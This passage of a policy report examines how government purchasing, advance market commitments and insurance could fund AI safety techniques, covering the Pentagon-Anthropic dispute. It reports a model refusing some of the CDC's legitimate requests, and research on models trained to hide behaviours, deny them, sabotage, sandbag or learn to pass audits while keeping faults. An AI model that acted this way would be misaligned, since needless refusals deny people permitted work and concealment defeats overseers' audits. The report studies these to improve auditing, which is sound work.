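The assessors may need many tests to show that a system rarely fails. If a system fails at a rate of *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher with 95 per cent confidence, the assessors need this chance to be at most 5 per cent, which takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The test claims must also resemble real ones, and the model must not behave differently when it detects a test.

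Testing can therefore support a claim about everyday reliability much more easily than a claim that a disaster is very unlikely. To support the second claim, assessors would need other evidence, such as a formal proof or an understanding of the model's internal workings. An agency that required such evidence could create demand for the techniques that developers now have least reason to pay for. But if no bidder could meet the requirement, the agency would have to drop it or go without the system, much as California had to scale back its zero-emission car rule.

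### One version for everybody or one for the government

If a developer sells the same model to everyone, its commercial customers also get the safety the government requires. But the developer can avoid this by making a separate version for the government.

Suppose a purchasing condition would cost a developer 0.1 per cent of its commercial sales, because the safer model is slower or refuses more requests, and a separate government version would cost $20 million a year.

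| Commercial sales per year | Cost of applying the condition to everyone | Cheaper way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | One version |
| $10 billion | $10 million | One version |
| $50 billion | $50 million | Separate version |

The break-even point in this invented example is $20 billion in sales. Above it, commercial customers get no benefit from the condition, so the biggest developers are the most likely to keep a costly condition out of their ordinary products. A condition that improves the product would reach those products whatever the developer's sales, but the developer would probably have adopted it anyway.

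Anthropic makes a separate version of its Claude model, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. It has fewer safeguards than the commercial version, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Its users are also allowed to do things that Anthropic forbids other customers to do, such as offensive cyber operations.

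Government users can have good reasons to want fewer safeguards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Anthropic's model, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. A purchasing rule that required more refusals would have made this problem worse.

### How much a developer stands to lose

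In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, or an average of at most $100 million a year. The department could spend much less.

Anthropic's value gives a rough idea of how small the defence agreement is relative to the company's sales. Investors reportedly valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion by September 2026, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Few large companies are worth a hundred times their annual sales. Even if Anthropic were, it would have sales of about $9 billion a year, and the agreement would make up about 1 per cent of that. At a more ordinary ratio of value to sales, its sales would be higher and the agreement's share much smaller.

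| | Government purchases per year | Total sales per year | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US integrated circuits, 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| US integrated circuits, 1978 | $208 million | $2.08 billion | 10% |
| Anthropic's 2025 defence agreement | At most $100 million on average | At least $9 billion, inferred from its valuation | About 1% at most |

This compares one company with whole markets, and leaves out Anthropic's sales to other agencies and to contractors who use Claude in government work. The agreement would also have mattered more to the company when it was signed, more than a year before the valuation. Still, a chipmaker that refused to sell to the government in 1962 had no other customers, while Anthropic could lose the agreement and keep nearly all its business.

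A government contract that makes up a small share of a developer's sales can be enough to pay for a cheap safety technique. The accident-prevention technique in the earlier example would have left the developer $8 million a year worse off. The developer would accept a contract requiring the technique if the contract earned it more than $8 million a year in profit. At a 30 per cent profit margin, that takes about $27 million in annual sales, well below the defence agreement's ceiling.

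Purchasing has much less influence over a technique whose cost grows with the developer's commercial business. At the same margin, the defence agreement would earn the developer at most $30 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in sales would not give up $50 million in sales to keep the agreement, though it might pay $20 million for a separate version. If the department spent only half the ceiling, the profit would fall to $15 million, less than the cost of the separate version, and the developer would do better to refuse the contract. So a government with little buying power should ask for things with a fixed cost, such as an outside audit or a better test, rather than a slower or more restricted product.

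### Pressure that does not depend on sales

The government can also offer security approvals that a developer can't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in 2025 it won approval to handle the most sensitive unclassified government data. A company with such approvals has more to lose than its current orders, and the approvals may reassure banks and other cautious customers.

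Government testing can also help developers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Defense Department and cloud companies test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. They give it tasks that resemble real work and compare its answers with people's answers and earlier baselines. Anthropic does not supervise the tests but responds to the department's feedback. Since Anthropic can't see how the department uses the model afterwards, this feedback may be its best source of information about failures in classified work.

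The government can put much more pressure on a developer through other companies. When the Defense Department moved to bar its contractors from using Claude in 2026, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That is potentially many times the value of the defence agreement. Anthropic had reason to stress the possible losses because it was asking a court for urgent relief, and its reported valuation rose after the ban.

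Agencies also need the best models, and a threat not to buy is weak when only one or two companies can supply them. In April 2026, weeks after President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, the company was briefing officials on its new model, Mythos, which has advanced hacking abilities. According to news reports cited by the court, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. CNAS warns that if any one AI provider becomes too big to fail, the government will find it harder to protect its interests.

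### What the government's new contract clause requires

The White House budget office tells agencies how to buy AI. One 2024 memorandum covered risk management for AI systems used by government, and another covered purchasing, including incident reporting. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a December 2025 memorandum advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing suppliers to reveal sensitive technical data such as a model's internal settings. This protects trade secrets but may limit what an outside assessor can examine.

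The General Services Administration (GSA), which makes many purchases for other agencies, went further and wrote a standard contract clause. It published the first draft on 6 March 2026. The clause would have overridden every other contract term on AI, including the seller's licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

The draft would have required suppliers to license their AI systems for all lawful purposes. The digital rights group EFF objected that agencies interpret the law loosely, and that the draft also forbade the systems to refuse a request because of the company's policies. This was nearly the opposite of a safety condition, because a developer would have had to switch off any safeguard of that kind that got in an agency's way.

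Some industry groups also opposed the draft. MacKenzie reports in *ARI warns GSA* that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, thought it would slow the government's adoption of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned that lawful uses could still violate public norms on privacy and policing. EFF and three other groups pointed out that developers train many restrictions into the model itself, so they can't simply remove them for one customer.

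The Foundation for American Innovation agreed with GSA that the government should seek secure systems, protection for its data and usable human oversight. But it wanted a short list of basic requirements, with stricter ones added to individual orders according to their risk.

GSA revised the draft in June, but Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, including to its rules on open-source AI and "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version, issued on 28 September, applies only when AI is a material feature of what the government is buying (Mondaq, 2026, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*). It took effect on 19 October as a temporary departure from the normal regulations, and GSA plans a formal rule with another round of public comment. Some critics who welcomed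 the final clause still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

The final clause contains several terms related to safety. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describe these:

- The supplier must use reasonable efforts to make the model accurate, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory.
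- The government may run automated tests of the model for safety, truthfulness and bias, and may suspend its use at any time.
- The supplier must tell the government within seven days of a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or performance.
- The supplier must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours.
- Agencies must have commercially reasonable means to oversee the system, intervene and trace what it did.

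These terms should make it easier for the government to notice a problem, but they don't set a minimum level of safety. A supplier must report when its safeguards become weaker, but it can comply with safeguards that were weak from the start. The government has the right to test the model but doesn't have to do so before awarding the contract. For a system that works in several steps, the supplier must summarize the recorded steps but doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning. So the clause creates some demand for monitoring and testing, but hardly any for interpretability or formal guarantees.

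FedScoop and MeriTalk don't list a licence for all lawful purposes among the final terms, though this doesn't prove GSA dropped it. The clause still overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. So a developer that forbids a use only in its written policy could lose that protection if the policy conflicts with the clause.

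### Costs for small suppliers and inexperienced buyers

A safety condition can cost small suppliers a much larger share of their sales than it costs large suppliers. If a safety case costs $2 million to prepare, it would equal 2 per cent of the value of a $100 million contract but the full value of a $2 million contract. The Foundation for American Innovation warned that GSA's draft would reduce the number of suppliers, raise prices and slow down updates. PSC, an association of government contractors, also asked for lighter compliance burdens and more time to adapt (PSC 2026).

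This is a serious objection, because in the 1960s the armed forces got many of their chips from new companies. The foundation also points to earlier federal rules that did not last. The budget office required software suppliers to attest to their security practices, then narrowed, postponed and finally withdrew the requirement. The government's approval process for cloud services became so slow that officials redesigned it to make approvals faster and easier to reuse.

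Reusing approvals would help with AI too. If one agency has checked a safety case, another buying the same model for a similar use could rely on most of that work. The government could also pay for the assessment, so that a small company's cost wouldn't depend on the size of its contract. Each new use would still need to be checked, since a model that is safe for drafting letters may not be safe for deciding benefit claims.

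Buyers also need enough expertise to know what to ask for. Brazil runs a public website that helps officials buy new technology of any kind. An official answers a questionnaire, and the site recommends a purchasing method and guides the official through it, with advice on risk assessment and contract wording. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* proposes an American version for AI. Brazil's site adds no requirements, so it doesn't oblige developers to make anything safer. But adding model safety cases to a site like this would be cheap, and a small agency could then use them without hiring specialists.

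### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without human control.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the lawful-use term. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use a law on defence production to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all agencies to stop using its products, and in March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under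 two laws.

The department argued that the armed forces could not let a supplier decide which lawful operations they could carry out. It said Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company for permission to make an exception to its restrictions. This concern is reasonable for a military buyer, because Congress and the courts are responsible for limiting the armed forces, and voters can't remove the head of a technology company.

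But the department had the simpler option of buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo obtained by the press, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called the safety measures in that deal "safety theater". He runs a competitor, so his opinion is not independent evidence.

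Two courts then reached different results. In August a federal court in California struck down the designation under the first law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given the company a proper chance to respond. It also noted that the government now conceded Claude was no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

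In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. That law also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also rejected the claim of retaliation. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now exclude any supplier that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked.

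The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov once it was in use. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

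On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

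Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company can keep its promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This is a prediction about how developers will behave, and it is too early to know whether others have removed safeguards because of the ruling. But the ruling at least makes it riskier to sell the Defense Department a model trained to refuse some lawful requests.

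### Safeguards the customer does not want

The federal government has asked for some kinds of safety and resisted others:

| Property of the system | Who is mainly harmed without it | What federal buyers have asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and honesty about uncertainty | The agency and the people it serves | Reasonable efforts by the supplier |
| Security of government data | The agency | Prompt reports of incidents |
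| Human oversight | The agency and people affected by its decisions | Commercially reasonable means |
| Refusals under the developer's own policies | Often outsiders | A ban, in GSA's March draft |
| Limits on mass surveillance | The people under surveillance | Removal, by the Pentagon |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Civilians and the armed forces' own troops | Removal, by the Pentagon |

A government buyer mostly wants safeguards that protect its own work. Early government chip orders benefited others because commercial customers wanted reliable chips too. A government that insists on accurate, secure models could likewise improve the models everyone uses, at least where developers offer all customers the same version. But a government can also use its purchases to weaken protections for outsiders.

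A purchasing condition could help with one of Anthropic's two restrictions, the one on autonomous weapons. The company opposed this use largely because it thought Claude was not reliable enough. The armed forces have their own reasons to care about reliability, since an unreliable weapon can kill their own troops. They could require a safety case that states how often the weapon may choose the wrong target, and have independent assessors test whether it meets that limit. If Claude failed the test, the department would have a military reason to keep the restriction, and if it passed, Anthropic's argument about reliability would be weaker.

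Better testing would not settle the dispute over surveillance. Anthropic objected that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more accurate system could make such surveillance more effective, and the people being watched are not the customer. The agency that wants to watch them is a poor choice to write the condition that protects them. Congress could set that condition by law for every agency and supplier, as it did for the power stations that had no reason of their own to buy scrubbers. Agencies could not then waive it the way they waived the Orange Book's security requirements, and a developer that respected it would not lose contracts to a less cautious competitor.

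## What contracts could carry a safety technique until someone else pays for it?

A law or purchasing rule can require a safety technique only after somebody has developed it. Until then, a company or laboratory has to spend money on work that may fail. This section calls that company or laboratory the supplier, to distinguish it from the AI developers who would use the technique. The supplier's contract with its funder determines which of them loses the money if the work fails.

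| Contract | When the funder pays | Who loses if the work fails | What somebody must be able to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | In advance | The funder | The quality of the people and the plan |
| Cost-reimbursed research contract | As the supplier spends | The funder | Costs, and whether the supplier did the agreed work |
| Milestone payments | After each agreed step | The funder for finished steps, the supplier for the current one | Each step |
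| Prize | After a successful demonstration | The supplier, along with every other losing entrant | The result, on one occasion |
| Advance market commitment | With each sale | The supplier | The result, and its quality in continued use |

Suppose a supplier spends $40 million on a project that fails. A funder who gave a grant for the full cost loses $40 million, while one who offered a prize loses nothing. If the funder instead agreed to four milestone payments of $10 million each and the project fails during the third step, the funder loses $20 million and the supplier loses whatever it has spent since the second payment.

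Suppliers usually know more than funders about their own chances of success. A grant or a cost-reimbursed contract gives them a reason to exaggerate those chances, as Hitch saw with aircraft companies. A supplier that exaggerates its chances of winning a prize mostly harms its own investors. But it has to find investors who believe that the funder will pay years later.

A prize pays for one demonstration, and the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge had to set aside extra money to get the winning tools used. An advance market commitment pays for each use. It also addresses what economists call hold-up. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, a buyer can bargain the price down to little more than the cost of production, because refusing to sell would not recover the company's investment. A company that expects this invests too little. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing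 Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model the commitment as a solution to hold-up and find that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to completion.

### A $1.5 billion promise to buy vaccines

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that then killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe the terms. A company signed a ten-year contract to supply a fixed number of doses each year for at most $3.50 each. Poor countries were expected to need 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised *X* million of them received this part of the fund:

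company's share = (*X* / 200) × $1.5 billion

The fund paid this as a subsidy on the company's first sales. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to $225 million under the formula.

The formula rewarded companies for building large factories. With a plain subsidy per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole $1.5 billion over time. A larger factory would only have brought the money in sooner.

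By 2016 the programme was distributing more than 160 million doses a year, and by 2018 nearly half the children in the eligible countries were getting the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues report that the programme immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The price later fell to $2.90 a dose, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $137.

These results do not show that the commitment sped up the invention of the vaccines. By 2007, a vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and vaccines for the strains in poor countries were in late-stage trials. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without the commitment, or at what price. NBER titled its summary *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations*, which is a stronger claim than Kremer and colleagues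 make.

The evidence that the commitment sped up supply is better. Gavi, which ran the programme, also supported purchases of a rotavirus vaccine over a similar period, but without a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for pneumococcus than for rotavirus. If pneumococcal coverage had grown at the rotavirus rate, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised. But this compares only two vaccines, which may have spread at different speeds for other reasons. The three economists had also helped to design the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside review, called for further checks on how robust the estimates are.

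Kremer and colleagues also argue that because the vaccine cost only $83 per year of healthy life gained, even a small chance of speeding it up justified the commitment. This argument is sound for a vaccine whose benefits doctors have measured, but nobody can yet calculate a similar figure for an AI safety technique.

In *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim also examine Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, which used similar promises to buy. They see strong promise in such commitments but conclude that other support is needed alongside them. The pneumococcal programme supports this conclusion, since its third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, received substantial research funding before it qualified in 2019.

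### A commitment for an audit tool

Advance market commitments for AI safety seem to be at the discussion stage. A reader commenting on *[Linkpost] How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group that is considering one for AI safety credits.

An invented example shows what a commitment might cost. A supplier wants to build a tool that finds hidden faults in AI models. Development costs $40 million and has a 50 per cent chance of success. If it works, the supplier will sell 50 audits, and each will cost $0.5 million to perform. The supplier breaks even at the price *p*, in millions of dollars, where its expected profit on the audits equals the cost of development:

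0.5 × 50 × (*p* − 0.5) = 40, so *p* = 2.1

If AI developers would pay $0.8 million per audit, the funder has to add $1.3 million to reach $2.1 million. For 50 audits, the funder would pay at most $65 million. Since it pays nothing if the tool fails, its expected cost is $32.5 million.

A grant could have the same expected cost as the commitment. A funder could pay the $40 million in advance and claim the $0.3 million surplus on each audit that developers buy at $0.8 million. The surplus would total $15 million if the tool worked, or $7.5 million on average, so the expected cost would again be $32.5 million. But under the commitment, the supplier rather than the funder loses the $40 million if the tool fails.

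At the break-even price, the supplier has an even chance of gaining or losing $40 million. Few small companies could accept that, so a real price would have to be higher. The calculation also ignores delay. The table shows how the result changes if the funder has to allow for delay, a less promising project or a rival supplier:

| What changes | Break-even price | Top-up per audit | Most the funder could pay | Funder's expected cost |
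|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.1m | $1.3m | $65m | $32.5m |
| The chance of success is 25% | $3.7m | $2.9m | $145m | $36m |
| Sales come three years after the spending, and investors want 15% a year | $2.9m | $2.1m | $107m | $53m |
| Two suppliers try independently and share the audits if both succeed | $2.6m | $1.8m | $92m | $69m |

The funder doesn't know the supplier's costs or chances of success, so it may set the price too low and attract nobody. Kremer and colleagues argue that vaccine funders should therefore err on the side of paying too much. In one of their calculations, a price of $3.50 was better than $2 even if the risk of companies refusing the lower price was only 4 per cent. The same reasoning applies to audits only if a good audit is worth far more than it costs.

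In the vaccine programme, countries paid part of the price themselves. Kremer and colleagues see such payments as a useful test for products still far from the market, because buyers will not contribute to a product that meets the specification but not their needs. The developers' $0.8 million would be a weaker test, because a developer might prefer an audit that finds nothing. The funder would therefore have to judge for itself how good the tool is.

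### What auditors can find in 2026

The funder needs a test that a tool can pass only by finding faults that matter. Natural faults are hard to use because the true answer is often unknown, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes. Researchers instead train a fault into a model and see whether an auditor finds it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 language models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

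The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58 per cent with the best additional tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many different fragments of text, which the model under investigation continued. Some tools made the agent perform worse because it followed false leads.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers made the test models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6 per cent on the easiest group, but on the hardest no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a contract specified tests on only the easiest group, the funder could therefore pay for a tool that barely improves on ordinary chat on the hardest.

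Careless training can also distort the test. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that some published test models had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation or reason naturally. One tool for reading a model's internal states tended to work better on less damaged models. A funder would therefore have to inspect the test models as well as the audit tools.

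A supplier that knows which faults to expect can build a tool that detects only those. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare, and mixed them with eight clean ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access only to the models' predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But a script the researchers wrote for the three kinds of flaw they had planted found all 24.

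Astra also reported many other problems. A program checked 1,089 of these reports, and 60 per cent failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, while 15 per cent of all the checked reports described something that was not in the model. An audit contract that rewarded suppliers only for finding faults would encourage them to report everything they could think of.

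The number of test models matters too. Astra's three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs gave little more information than one run on each of the 24 models would have. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 99 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one fault in ten, a tool would have to find the fault in each of 29 separate models, by the same formula as for safety cases.

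Auditing is harder when models deliberately hide what they are doing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and did not wrongly flag either of two harmless ones. But Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies models that deliberately do badly in tests, but its experiment had only ten test models and one team of auditors, too few to give a reliable detection rate.

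### When a tool passes the test and misses the fault

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model to show a single behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of it, while a natural fault could be spread more widely.

Suppose the audit tool finds 90 per cent of planted faults but only 20 per cent of natural ones. It passes the test, and the supplier sells its 50 audits. If each audited model has one serious natural fault, the tool finds ten and misses 40. The funder and the developers together have paid $105 million, or $10.5 million for each fault found, and 40 models with serious faults have received clean reports.

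Even the faults a tool finds are hard to interpret. If a tool known to catch 60 per cent of faults finds 12, the model probably has about 20. If that share is unknown, the result shows only that there are at least 12. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the formal point that such an audit gives only an upper limit on how well-behaved the system is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that its own automated audits measure how a model behaves in staged scenarios, which the model may recognise as artificial. They do not establish what it would do in real use.

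There is some evidence that auditing tools can find behaviours nobody planted. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, and another brought out unplanted ones that Anthropic had described in its report on Claude 4, including a state the company called "spiritual bliss". A funder could build on this by asking developers to keep their own discoveries secret until the tool has examined the same model.

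A specification based on these experiments might work like this:

1. An independent laboratory plants faults in new models using several training methods, and adds some clean models. It keeps the faults secret.
2. The supplier gets one attempt at each model.
3. The tool has to reach the required detection rate on the hardest group as well as on average, and stay below a limit on false reports.
4. The laboratory repeats the test every year with new models and faults.
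5. The funder holds back part of each payment until the tool has also found natural faults that the developer or another auditor has confirmed.

The fifth condition is the most valuable but the hardest to enforce, because a developer may deny that something is a fault. The contract also has to guarantee the auditor access to models. Otherwise, a supplier could build a good tool and earn nothing because no developer would give it access. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) observed that outside evaluators already struggle to get enough access to models and that stricter security will make this harder.

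### Choosing a contract for each technique

| Technique | What a funder can measure now | Suitable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Attacks blocked and legitimate requests refused | Prize or commitment |
| Containment of agents | Escapes during staged attacks | Prize, then commitment |
| Audit tools | Planted faults found and false reports | Milestones, then a small commitment |
| Formal guarantees | Whether a proof is correct, but less easily whether it describes the real world | Milestones |
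| Interpretability | Some success on planted faults | Grants, with prizes for particular tasks |
| Scalable oversight | Performance on tasks that people can still check | Mainly grants |

Audit tools are not ready for a large commitment. On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the average detection rate across tools was 22.2 per cent. If the specification required 80 per cent on models that hard, nobody could say whether the chance of success was 50 per cent or 5, and a supplier would struggle to borrow $40 million against the commitment. With milestone payments at, say, 40 and 60 per cent detection, the funder could learn how difficult the problem is and stop if progress stalled. The independent laboratory would also have to build the test models, which any later commitment would need.

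Grants suit work that nobody can specify in advance. Research on overseeing AI systems more capable than people is hard to specify because the obvious test requires a system that does not exist and a judge who knows the right answers. A prize for performance on today's systems might draw researchers towards methods that work only on those. A cost-reimbursed contract is useful when the funder may want to change the work's direction and has staff who can supervise it, so it suits DARPA better than a small foundation with few grantmakers.

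A funder can use more than one contract for the same technique. Kremer and colleagues intended advance market commitments to supplement research grants. A grant for the first $20 million of the audit tool would halve the amount the supplier has at risk. At the original 50 per cent chance of success, the break-even price would fall from $2.1 million to $1.3 million. The funder's expected cost would still be $32.5 million, but it would spend $20 million of that even if the tool failed.

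### Publication, rivals and misuse of the tool

A publicly funded supplier should normally publish its method so that other people can check and improve it. Rivals could also copy it, but the top-up guaranteed by the commitment compensates the supplier for this loss. The funder could let the supplier keep the method private until the fiftieth audit, then require publication. The funder should keep the planted faults secret while the test is in use.

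A second supplier protects the funder if the first one fails, raises its prices or becomes too friendly with the companies it audits. In the table above, using two independent suppliers instead of one raises the chance of getting at least one working tool from 50 to 75 per cent, and the expected cost from $32.5 million to about $69 million. The vaccine programme held back money for later suppliers, which may have helped to attract the Serum Institute. Kremer and colleagues warn that holding back money weakens the first supplier's incentive when the product is still far off. The funder could instead begin with one supplier and require it to teach a rival once the tool works, as the armed forces did with chip suppliers.

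Audit tools can also help developers make AI systems more capable. The funder can reduce this risk by paying only for finding dangerous behaviour and by asking reviewers to judge, before publication, whether the method would mainly improve performance.

If a developer uses the audit tool during training, the model might learn to pass the audit while keeping the fault. The models in AuditBench became harder to audit when researchers used more effective training to stop them from confessing. An audit contract should therefore forbid developers from training models on the tool's results, and the auditor should keep one version of the tool hidden from developers.

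### Who pays when the funder leaves

Once the supplier has recovered its development costs, each audit costs only $0.5 million to perform. If developers really would pay $0.8 million, the market is only slow to adopt audits, and the funder can stop after 50. Developers have some reason to pay, since incidents can halt their business. Anthropic has offered money for outside evaluation tools, according to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*, though it was unclear how the company would share the results with the rest of the industry.

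If developers would pay only $0.3 million per audit, the funder would have to add at least $0.2 million to each one for as long as anyone wanted them. A law requiring independent audits would remove the need for this subsidy, as pollution standards did for scrubbers. The early commitment would still have been useful, because legislators could see that the tool worked and what it cost before requiring it.

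Insurers are another possible source of money. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that the government should make the leading AI developers insure themselves against specific catastrophes. He works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the article.

Trout argues that because the benefits of safety research spill over to other developers, an insurer covering all the leading developers would have a better reason to pay for it than any one developer. The insurer would gain from fewer claims at every company. Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, because the developers would then share the savings.

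In the earlier example of the $100 billion accident, a technique costing $10 million a year was worth only $2 million a year to a developer with $2 billion to lose. Suppose five such developers each have $2 billion of cover from the same insurer, and $10 million of shared research reduces the risk equally at all five. The insurer saves $10 million a year in expected claims and breaks even. Society would gain $500 million a year, so the insurer would still turn down many projects worth funding.

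American nuclear power is Trout's main precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that covered only the institute's members. The inspections now affect the operators' premiums. However, another insurer already covered the operators' liability when the accident happened, so insurance alone had not been enough to prevent it.

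Trout's proposal depends on several details of the law:

- **Size.** He suggests cover of about $2 billion or more for each developer. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of the cover. He expects the ordinary market to fail much beyond $500 million, so the government would have to push developers into a mutual or insurers into a joint scheme.
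- **Captives.** A large company can insure itself through a subsidiary, known as a captive. Trout would forbid this because a captive has little reason to disagree with its owner or to pay for research that helps competitors.
- **Liability.** If courts hold a company liable only when it falls below the industry's usual standard, a single insurer may prefer to keep that standard low. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

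Insurers would also find it hard to price the risk, because they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Trout points out that they price some rare risks reasonably well once they recognise them, but that they were unprepared for terrorism before 2001 and for business closures in the pandemic. He also accepts that insurers would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to their customers' current products. Grants would still have to cover that research.

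Buying audits makes more sense for an insurer. With $2 billion at stake, a $0.8 million audit pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a full claim by 0.04 percentage points. The insurer also wants to know about faults before it sets the premium, so it has less reason than the developer to prefer a lenient auditor.

None of these later customers is certain, so the funder needs an exit date. It could end the commitment after 50 audits or six years, whichever comes first. A date matters in AI because a tool built for today's models may be useless on their successors. The vaccine programme still had $262 million uncommitted about ten years after its launch, which was tolerable because children still needed protection from the same bacterium.

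The funder should also lower its top-up in steps before the contract ends. If the top-up fell from $1.3 million to $0.6 million for the last ten audits, developers would have to pay $1.5 million each or the supplier would have to accept less. Both would know this from the start, and the supplier could recover the $7 million through a slightly higher top-up on the first 40 audits. If sales collapsed during the last ten, the funder would learn that demand had depended on the larger top-up while it still had time to ask legislators for a rule.
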